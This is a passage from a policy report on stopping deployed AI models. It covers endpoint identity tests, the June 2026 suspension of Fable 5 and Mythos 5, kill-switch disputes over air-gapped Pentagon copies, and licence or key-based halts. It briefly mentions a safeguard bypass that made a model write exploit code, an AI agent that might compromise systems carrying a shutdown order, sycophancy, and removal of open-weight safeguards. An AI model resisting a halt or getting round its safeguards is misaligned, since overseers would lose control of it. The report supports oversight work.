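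Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that needs only the text of the answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy of the model, several times each, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Software then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. The distance between the two sets is:

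distance = average match within the reference set + average match within the endpoint's set − 2 × average match between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If the averages within the sets are both 12 and the average between them is 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the software randomly divides all the answers into two new sets and recalculates the distance, many times over. If only 1% of these divisions give a distance of 6 or more, the endpoint is probably serving something different.

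With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression or hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. In a separate experiment, the test always distinguished different models, except for pairs within the Llama family. The examples given of those pairs had detection rates of 75% and 76%.

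After a halt, a tester using this method could mistake a compressed copy of the halted model for a new model, because the method detects differences from the original and compression introduces them. The size of the distance helps somewhat, since models from one family tend to give similar answers. But Gao and colleagues also found that some hosts' versions of a model were further from the original than an entirely different model would have been.

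The tester also needs reference answers collected before the halt, because no copy of the model should be running afterwards. A regulator could collect a few thousand while the model is in normal use and keep the prompts secret so that no host can prepare for them.

Another approach is to identify closed models by the limits of their knowledge, as *KBF* (2026) does in experiments on 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families. Renaming a model wouldn't change those limits, and moderate compression probably wouldn't change them much.

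A host might also send only some requests to the halted model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this. After a halt, the tester would score each answer by how improbable it is under the replacement model, adjust for settings that affect all the answers, such as how much randomness the host allows, and count the answers that remain improbable. Scoring requires the replacement's weights, so the developer would probably have to do it while the regulator watched.

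When a different model supplied 10% of the answers, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it with 200 requests in 13 of 16 settings. Across 26 endpoints with no substitution, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. But even with 400 requests, the test completely missed the previous release of the same model when it ran on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. After a halt, the replacement is quite likely to be a neighbouring release of the halted model, which may be the hardest case to detect.

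In *API-TAIL*'s short-answer experiments, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected none of the 10% mixtures once its threshold allowed for honest differences in settings. A regulator should therefore treat a pass as weak evidence. A suspicious result is a good reason to visit the host and check the fingerprint of the weights on its machines.

### The stop mechanism as a target

Some critics of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that a mechanism for stopping AI models would create a new danger. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, compares the mechanism to an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to read protected messages, and the next year researchers found a flaw that let others exploit it. The article argues that a required kill switch would likewise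 put a deliberate weakness in systems that banks, power grids and water companies increasingly use. Foreign governments might also avoid American AI if they knew that someone in the United States could turn it off.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a similar complaint about risks to infrastructure and favors rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead of a kill switch.

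The main reply is that most of these controls already exist, because nobody could run a large AI service without them. Staff suspend abusive accounts, engineers take regions out of service for repairs, and cloud companies retire old models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, although no law required it to have a kill switch. Someone who stole an administrator's credentials could already cause an outage.

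The comparison with the Clipper Chip is also loose, as the CyberScoop article partly concedes. The chip's weakness exposed private messages, whereas a halt makes a service unavailable. An attacker who triggered a halt would not get the weights or anyone's conversations, and the developer could restart the model from its intact files. The outage could still seriously harm customers who depend on the model.

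This reply is weaker if a law leads developers to build new shutdown mechanisms. At present, an attacker who wanted to stop a model everywhere might have to break into the developer and several cloud companies. If the developer connected its own controls and the cloud companies' controls to one command, a single break-in could be enough. A channel for government orders would add another risk, since an attacker could cause a worldwide outage with a convincing forged order.

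A developer can reduce this risk by keeping each partner's controls separate and having staff send a signed notice to each partner. It can also require two people to approve a complete halt, provided that enough approvers are on call to respond quickly. Both measures add a few minutes, which is usually an acceptable delay for protection against a false order. The delay is too long when an AI agent is already spreading to other machines, so the developer could let one person pause a single agent or region and require a second approval only for stopping everything.

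The model itself could also interfere with a halt. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI agent might compromise the computer systems that carry a shutdown order. No AI agent should therefore be able to alter the accounts and machines that control a halt. A tester can check this by giving a person an agent's credentials and asking them to try to alter those accounts and machines.

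## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both from every customer that evening and had restored them by 1 July. The withdrawal was an unplanned test of a shutdown under real pressure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes one of the models as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Outsiders recorded enough of the withdrawal to check part of the company's account.

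Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on 11 June, the day before the order.

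### An order about access

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as an "is informed" letter, which his department uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department sends such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, but had never sent one this broad. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving the models to any foreign national anywhere, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

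The government did not publish the letter, which became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. For the four days before that, outsiders had to judge Anthropic's compliance by the company's own description of what it had to do.

Lawyers doubt that the department had this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter treats remote use of a model as an export, although the department took the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The order restricted who could use the models. As reported, it did not require Anthropic to end inference, account for its copies or erase any of them, so full compliance would be evidence only that Anthropic could cut users off.

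### From the order to the last answer

Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time. The next recorded times come from status notices, which services such as IsDown and Pingoru copy and time-stamp. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) contains Anthropic's notice, its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) contains Amazon's, and Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) contains one from Netlify, a web-hosting company that resells access to models.

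Willison (2026), a software developer, kept a better record of when Fable 5 stopped answering. Willison's script sent the model a short greeting through Anthropic's API about once a minute and logged each result.

| Eastern time | UTC | After the order | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:21pm | 21:21 | | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50pm | 00:50 | 3 h 29 min | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access |
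| 9:01pm | 01:01 | 3 h 40 min | Willison can still use Fable 5 in the chat application and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
| 9:26pm | 01:26 | 4 h 5 min | Amazon posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 9:58pm | 01:58 | 4 h 37 min | Willison's script gets its last answer |
| 9:59pm | 01:59 | 4 h 38 min | The script gets its first error |
| 4:25am | 08:25 | 11 h 4 min | Netlify posts a notice that requests are failing |

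None of the three notices gives the time of the last output. Anthropic's was titled "We've suspended access", but Willison was still getting answers more than an hour later. Amazon's records a request "for all users in all regions" but does not confirm that Amazon had carried it out. Netlify posted its notice once its staff knew about the failures. If Netlify's gateway sent requests to Anthropic's API, those requests had probably been failing for about six and a half hours by then.

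A regulator who relied on the notices alone would therefore conclude that Anthropic took 3 hours 29 minutes to cut off access, when at least one customer had access for another 69 minutes. Willison's log covers only one account and one route, so other customers may have lost access earlier or later. It doesn't cover Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

The 4 hours 38 minutes also include several steps that a developer ought to time separately. Anthropic's lawyers had to read the letter, somebody had to decide what to do, and engineers had to make the change, which may have taken only minutes. Anthropic's internal records should contain the times of the decision, the first command and the last output on each service. Those times would be much more useful than the total for predicting how long the next shutdown would take.

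### The 90-minute deadline

Many reports mention a 90-minute deadline, but they differ on when it began. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts it from the written order, so it would have expired at about 6:50pm. Outlook Business reports that the models disappeared within the 90 minutes, but Willison's log shows that they did not.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a more convincing sequence of events. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat. The letter came more than four hours later. Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before the export controls. Anthropic has since described the order as taking effect immediately, which would rule out a 90-minute period after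 it arrived.

According to this account, Anthropic chose not to act on the call, so both models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30pm. Anthropic's source complained that the caller gave no details of the threat, and its officials later argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

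According to Politico, as summarised by Digital Today, the administration asked for a voluntary withdrawal before it imposed any controls, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, took about an hour and a quarter to come to the phone. On 18 June four members of Congress, including sponsors of both House bills on AI oversight, asked Lutnick when the government had first raised its concerns and whether it had asked for a voluntary pause. Their questions are in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office.

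Anthropic took 4 hours 38 minutes to suspend the models, measured from the letter, or almost nine hours measured from the 1pm call. Any rule that sets a time limit for a halt therefore has to define which event the limit is measured from. A developer's procedure should specify whether an official's phone call is enough to act on, who has to be on the call, and what the company will do if the caller won't give a reason. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic would obey a formal order, but much weaker evidence of how quickly it would act on a warning it disagreed with.

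### Why everyone lost access

The order concerned only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but American customers lost the models too. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition of a foreign national covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents, as well as organisations not incorporated in the United States.

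To comply without suspending everyone, Anthropic would have had to block users by nationality, cutting off a French engineer visiting Boston but not an American colleague. Billing and IP addresses don't reveal a user's nationality, and one business account can serve employees from a dozen countries. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order gave it no time to build one. It therefore suspended the models for all users.

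A developer can choose which users to cut off only by facts it has already recorded. It knows which organisation owns each account, so it can cut off one organisation without affecting the others. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had done this quickly some weeks earlier, when the government asked it to end a telecommunications company's access to Mythos. Anthropic did not have its users' nationalities, so it could not select users on that basis.

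In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls for the nationality of AI users. Such controls would make a future order of this kind easier to follow, but checking the identity documents of hundreds of millions of people is a heavy burden for a power that a government may seldom use. It would be easier for a developer to tell the regulator beforehand which characteristics it can restrict access by, such as account, organisation, country of connection or type of use. An official drafting an order would then know that restricting access by any other characteristic would cut off all users.

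### The version that stayed on

Some organisations kept using a model called Mythos after 12 June. Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, a security company, confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Outlook Business. They were using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 200 organisations. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* also describes the version that remained in use as older than Mythos 5.

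The order very probably did not cover Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could lawfully keep it running, but Lutnick's wording leaves slight doubt. Harvard Law Review quotes his licence requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes a sentence about "the Mythos or Fable models", which could include the preview. This is probably shorthand for the same two models, since Lutnick again referred to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by number when he later relaxed and then withdrew the controls.

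Anthropic may still have been cautious about who could join the programme. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation to Glasswing but learned on the day of the order that it would not get access. Bloomberg could not establish how Anthropic was deciding who kept access, and the company declined to comment.

If the government feared what these models could do to other people's software, leaving Mythos Preview out of the order was a serious gap, because that model had already identified thousands of vulnerabilities. Anthropic had picked the organisations that could use Mythos Preview, which lowers the risk, but the order covered Mythos 5 even though it too had gone only to picked organisations.

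An order that names a single version of a model leaves the previous version running, while an order that names a family, such as "the Mythos models", lets the developer decide which models belong to it. Product names can also obscure that two products share one model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. An official can address these problems by identifying the weights by their fingerprints and requiring the developer to list every other model of similar ability still in use. The official can then add those models to the order or knowingly leave them running.

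### The return

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100, including government agencies. Anthropic said the organisations "operate and defend critical infrastructure", in an announcement quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

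Because the exemption included the organisations' foreign employees, Anthropic no longer had to know anybody's nationality. It had only to recognise the approved accounts.

By 30 June at the latest, Anthropic had restored access to Mythos 5 for some of the approved organisations, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. Both products use the same underlying model. A tester who sent requests to Fable 5 that day would have received only errors, but would have been wrong to conclude that the model had stopped, because it was still running for Mythos 5 users.

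Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own services the next day and promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. The promise implies that the suspension had ended access at all three partners.

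Independent monitors had been querying Fable 5 in the meantime. thinkBOLD's *Claude Fable 5 Status* (2026) describes checks every five minutes, or 288 a day, through each of two routes, Anthropic's API and the gateway OpenRouter. These checks are good evidence that the API stayed closed, but much weaker evidence about the partner clouds.

A clear error message made the monitors' task easier. Willison's first failed request returned the code 404, meaning "not found", with a sentence explaining that Fable 5 was not available and recommending Opus 4.8. Errors after the model's return were easier to misread. APIYI's *claude-fable-5 Frequent 503s · Availability Still Weak* (2026), a reseller's notice to customers on 1 July, reported that requests through Bedrock were often failing with code 503, "service unavailable", because AWS was short of capacity. Anyone who treated every failed request as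 a sign of a halt would have wrongly concluded that the model was still suspended.

Status records can mislead in the same way. Netlify marked its incident "resolved" on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned, presumably because its staff had decided they had nothing left to fix.

### Access ended, but the model probably kept running

There is strong evidence that Anthropic can cut off its customers. It ended access through its own services and three large partners on a few hours' notice, and an outsider's log confirms the cutoff on the API. The reported partner notices and the later restoration are consistent with the company's account.

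Some conditions made the suspension easier, though. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 was available as a substitute. Anthropic's leaders had been arguing with the government since that morning, so they were already awake. A model in use for a year would probably have more fine-tuned versions, more resellers and more customers with reasons to ask for an exception.

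Anthropic's own account suggests that inference continued inside the company during the suspension. In that period Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and found that it stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also described what the model might still reveal in the remaining cases. A developer can test a classifier on stored text, but it normally has to run the model to find out what the model reveals when the classifier fails.

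This would have been lawful, because the order left American staff free to use Fable 5, and it was probably necessary for fixing the fault. But it means the suspension is not evidence that Anthropic can end all inference. A developer that halts a model because the model is dangerous would have to stop this kind of work too, or ask the regulator for a written exception naming the machines and people involved.

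It is also unclear whether the copies on partners' machines stopped running. Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access, which can mean refusing requests while the model stays loaded and ready. AWS's shortage of capacity on 1 July might mean that it had given the machines to other models, which would have stopped some copies, but a rush of returning customers could also explain the shortage. AWS's records of what those machines were running between 13 June and 1 July would settle the question.

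Nobody ordered Anthropic to erase the weights, and at least one runnable copy of each model must have survived, because both models returned. This doesn't prove that the partners kept their copies. A fast connection can carry a few terabytes in about an hour, so AWS could have deleted its copies on 13 June, received new ones on the morning of 1 July and reopened the service the same day. AWS's entries in the custody record would show whether it did.

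## Copies in systems the developer cannot enter

Anthropic could cut off users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because their requests passed through machines that Anthropic or a commercial cloud company ran. Other customers run models inside networks that the developer cannot enter. A 2026 dispute over the Pentagon's networks produced sworn evidence that Anthropic cannot stop the copies there.

### How a model gets into a closed system

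Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive work on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. Hospitals and power companies sometimes isolate parts of their networks too. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic as the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

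The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains how these models reach the Pentagon:

1. Anthropic trains a model and provides it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Anthropic's part in the deployment ends there.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the model's security and its answers to prompts that resemble real work.
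3. Once the model has approval, military staff start using it. Anthropic cannot see their prompts.
4. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which goes through the same tests and completely replaces the old one.

Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the software that records them cannot block anything. Anthropic limits the Pentagon's use of Claude only by contract and has no technical means of enforcing those limits.

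On an air-gapped network, the developer can't receive usage data or send commands to the machines. Withholding a decryption key doesn't help either, because the customer's machines normally have it already.

### The Pentagon's fear of a remote switch

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to lift them, and it refused.

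On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He feared this partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would "cause their software to stop working".

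Anthropic sued in two courts, and on 20 March its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered Michael in a court declaration. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes him: "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch.'" Anthropic's staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to modify or disable the model, and could provide an update only if the government and its cloud company approved. AIChief reports that the declaration describes an air-gapped system managed by an outside contractor. It also reports that Ramasamy had previously overseen AI deployments, some of them classified, for government customers at Amazon Web Services.

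Newsday reports that Anthropic repeated the point on 22 April in a 96-page filing to the federal appeals court in Washington. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its opening brief that it no longer has access to Claude, and has no kill switch, once the Pentagon deploys it.

The government gradually gave up the claim. On 17 March Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A second declaration, four days after Ramasamy's, discussed only the risk of Anthropic tampering with a new version. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

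On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation in the California case, finding that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public. The government no longer claimed to have any evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a deployed model, and Lin treated this as a concession that the risk was "entirely unfounded".

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, on a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. Anthropic had denied that it had a kill switch. Bot Mutiny recounts that the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at subversion and deceit and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions.

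That second designation remains in force. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### How far to trust the denial

A developer facing a regulator would usually want to show that it can stop its models. Anthropic had the opposite incentive here. The customer feared that Anthropic could halt some copies, so Anthropic gave sworn evidence that it could not. If Ramasamy is right, Jack Clark's assurance to the BBC that Anthropic has systems for pulling the plug cannot apply to these copies.

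Anthropic expected the government's measures to cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The court record doesn't describe any independent inspection of the machines for a back door. But the Pentagon controls those machines and had a strong reason to expose a back door. It told the court that it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for intrusions, and it never claimed to have found any. Ramasamy's denial is therefore more credible than a routine attestation that no opponent has tried to disprove.

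The declaration covers the Pentagon's systems as they were in spring 2026. Anthropic's contract with another customer whose systems are closed might give it more access, and another developer might have negotiated different terms. Newsday reports that OpenAI agreed to supply the military after the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract, so a regulator should ask OpenAI the same questions.

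Anthropic still has some slower influence because it can refuse to supply the next version. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI three months later "will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. A customer that wants the newest model might feel pressure within months. But this does little to help a regulator stop an existing model, because the customer can keep running the old copy.

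A regulator should compare a developer's shutdown statement with what the developer has told its customers and the courts. If the developer has told a customer that it cannot interfere with the customer's copies, it cannot truthfully tell a regulator that it can halt every copy.

### Uninterrupted use against a halt

A military has good reasons to want a model that nobody outside can stop. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon does not have to accept a risk to critical systems "at pivotal moments for national defense". If soldiers rely on a model during an operation, a sudden stop could get them killed. A hospital that uses a model to flag urgent scans overnight has a similar worry. A remote halt would also require a way into a network that the customer closed to keep outsiders out.

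The US government's order in June cut off foreign users, which gives European defence ministries another reason to refuse any American-controlled off switch on their own systems.

The regulator can argue that because the customer did not build the model, the developer may discover a dangerous fault that the customer's staff would not recognise. A customer that depends on the model also has a reason to delay stopping it. If the model is deceiving its users, an air gap keeps the evidence from everyone else. If a shutdown law exempts closed systems, some of the most dangerous uses of AI may take place on copies that no outsider can stop.

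American law currently favours uninterrupted use, at least for the Pentagon. The appeals court's majority held that a supply chain risk includes the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to "deny" its function, even with good motives. A developer that built a remote halt into a Pentagon system to satisfy another regulator could count as such a risk. Lin read the older law as aimed at covert sabotage, so it might allow a switch disclosed in the contract. But her reading doesn't determine how the 2018 law applies.

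In the orders of 27 February, officials called Anthropic a danger to national security but also required it to keep providing the service. Hegseth said the company would continue supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

When the customer is part of the government, officials can resolve much of this conflict themselves. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would order the shutdown, while the Pentagon would control the machines. The president can give orders to both departments, so the developer would help most by warning the Pentagon quickly and explaining the fault in enough detail for it to act.

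In a contract with a private customer, the developer can promise never to demand a stop because it dislikes how the customer uses the model, and the customer can promise to stop when a named authority lawfully orders it. Anthropic offered the Pentagon something like the first promise on 4 March, in a draft clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. A regulator could test the second promise.

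### The customer's own procedure and statement

The simplest substitute for remote control is for the customer to stop the model itself and sign a statement that it has done so. Before any emergency, the customer should also provide a written procedure that:

- names an officer who can order the stop at any hour;
- covers backups and copies held by contractors;
- gives the date of the last practice stop and how long it took;
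- explains what staff will use while the model is off.

The procedure and statement show that somebody with access has accepted responsibility, and a practice stop shows that the procedure can work. Neither the developer nor the regulator can check the details from outside.

A military might refuse to disclose how many machines run the model, because the number would reveal how heavily it relies on the model. It could instead give the details to a cleared official and let the regulator see only the result. A hospital has less need for secrecy but may have no employee who knows how to stop a model that a contractor installed. In that case, the contractor should sign too.

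### Licences that lapse

A licence with an end date can stop a model that has no connection to the developer. The program that runs the model checks a signed licence file and stops working after the date in it. The customer has to load a new file each period to keep the model running, so whoever issues the files can halt it by withholding the next one.

A tester can let the licence expire on a spare machine and confirm that the model stops. This proves only that the original program stops the model when the licence expires. If the weights on the disk are readable, a customer with good engineers could run them with different software.

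A short licence allows a faster halt, but it has to be renewed more often, and each failed renewal causes an accidental halt. If one renewal in a thousand fails, perhaps because a courier is late or a clerk forgets, the chance of at least one accidental halt in a year with n renewals is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Licence length | Average wait after a decision to halt | Longest wait | Chance of an accidental stop in a year |
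|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 31% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 5% |
| 1 month | 15 days | 31 days | 1.2% |
| 3 months | 46 days | 92 days | 0.4% |

A grace period would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but each day of it would delay a deliberate halt by a day. Hospitals have reason to take the risk of an accidental shutdown seriously. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain for most of a day.

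A military would object more strongly to a deliberate stop, since a supplier that can decline to renew a licence has the power the Pentagon feared Anthropic had. Renewal can also be impractical, because a submarine on a three-month patrol cannot collect a new licence file every month.

### Hardware that needs a periodic key

A stronger version encrypts the weights and requires a physical device, such as a smart card, to decrypt them. Someone must replace or renew the device each period, and the customer must not be able to turn back its internal clock. Rewriting the program does not bypass this lock. If the hardware also keeps the decrypted weights away from administrators, a test with an expired device shows that the machine cannot load the model without a current one, but it cannot rule out that someone saved a decrypted copy earlier.

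Armed forces accept locks on vital equipment. Many American nuclear weapons have coded locks, but the codes come through the military's chain of command, not from the manufacturer. A military might accept a similar arrangement for a model, with a separate command issuing the cards. The developer would have no control over the halt, and the regulator would again depend on the military's word that the cards had expired.

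A hospital might worry about losing a card, or about the developer going bankrupt and leaving nobody to issue the next one. A regulator or an independent company could issue the cards instead, and the hospital could keep a sealed spare, though it would have to report using it. The spare would add one period to the longest possible wait for a halt.

### Inspection by a cleared official

An inspector with the right security clearance can enter the system, compare the fingerprint of the weights with the developer's record, watch the machines stop, and return later without warning. The public report could be a single sentence confirming that the listed copies have stopped. An inspection like this is the best evidence a regulator is likely to get from a closed system, although the inspector still relies on the customer for a complete list of machines.

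Anthropic obtained its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A regulator should therefore arrange for cleared inspectors long before it needs them.

Even an outsider with a security clearance may not get in, because militaries also restrict each secret to people who need it for their work. A reasonable compromise would be an inspector from inside the department who does not report to the commanders using the model. A hospital would mainly want to protect patient records, so it could let an inspector examine the machines and the model's files without opening any prompts.

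For a military, the most realistic combination seems to be a practised stop procedure and inspection by people with security clearance, because neither gives an outsider power over operations. A hospital could more easily accept a licence that lasts a month or more, if it has a grace period and a tested fallback.

### How long removal can take

Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave some, like the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. This shows how quickly customers can act when their own leadership wants to stop using a model.

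| Date in 2026 | Agency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | General Services Administration | Announced the immediate suspension of Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for agencies |
| 27 February | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude |
| 3 March | Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance |
| By 6 March | Treasury | Made Anthropic's models unavailable in its systems |
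| 5 March | Pentagon | Ordered removal from all its systems and networks within 180 days |

The fastest agencies only blocked access, which an administrator can do in minutes. The Pentagon had a much larger job because it had to remove Claude from its own networks, and contractors had to deal with products that had Claude built in. Trade associations told Lin's court that some of their members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

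The Pentagon apparently had no complete list of its contractors' uses of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court accepted that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of investigating every possible use by each main contractor. A regulator who asked for a full list would face the same delay.

The 180 days ended at the start of September. On 25 September, 210 days after Trump's order, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the appeals court's ruling allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude. This suggests that the removal was unfinished, though Huamani does not say how much remained.

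The phase-out is an imperfect measure of how long removal has to take. Lin suspended the February orders on 26 March, when they were only four weeks old, although the Pentagon could still lawfully change suppliers and the second designation stayed in force. Some agencies were also adopting Anthropic's technology. According to April news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use its new Mythos model. The six months were meant to give the Pentagon time to change suppliers, so nobody was trying to stop the model as fast as possible.

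In an emergency, the Pentagon's contractor could probably stop inference within hours and do the slower work of removing the copies later. A developer's entry for a closed system should therefore give separate times for stopping inference and for removing every copy. The Pentagon's 180-day limit applies only to removal. The time needed to stop inference has to be measured in a practice stop, which only the Pentagon and its contractors can carry out.

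## Published weights, derived models and products built on them

If Anthropic found a dangerous fault in Claude, it would know whom to warn at the Pentagon, though it could not enter the Pentagon's networks. A developer that publishes a model's weights often doesn't know who has them.

### After the download

A person who has downloaded a model can run it without contacting the developer again. The computer doesn't need to request a key, renew a licence or go online. The developer could supply a program that checks for a stop signal or an expired licence, but users could avoid the check by running the model with other software.

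*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Users of that model can also switch off any filters that come with it and, with enough fine-tuning, undo the safeguards trained into the weights.

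People also alter published models and pass them on. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its V4 Flash model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo compressed the model's 286 billion weights into an 81-gigabyte file, or about 2.3 bits per weight. A lab called 42ailab put an identical file on ModelScope, another hosting site, so that people in mainland China could download it directly. 42ailab's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* describes running the file entirely offline on a high-end personal computer. A Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory produced up to 26 tokens a second. These copies would still work if DeepSeek deleted its own files.

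The compressed version may be downloaded more often than the original. dev.co's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, an entry in a third-party catalogue, lists 2.4 million downloads in 30 days for DeepSeek's own files on Hugging Face, while dev.co's *deepseek-v4-gguf* lists 6.4 million for Sanfilippo's. The ratio is unreliable because the two figures may cover different weeks and Hugging Face may count the two formats differently. Still, DeepSeek would miss a large share of the downloads if it looked only at its own page.

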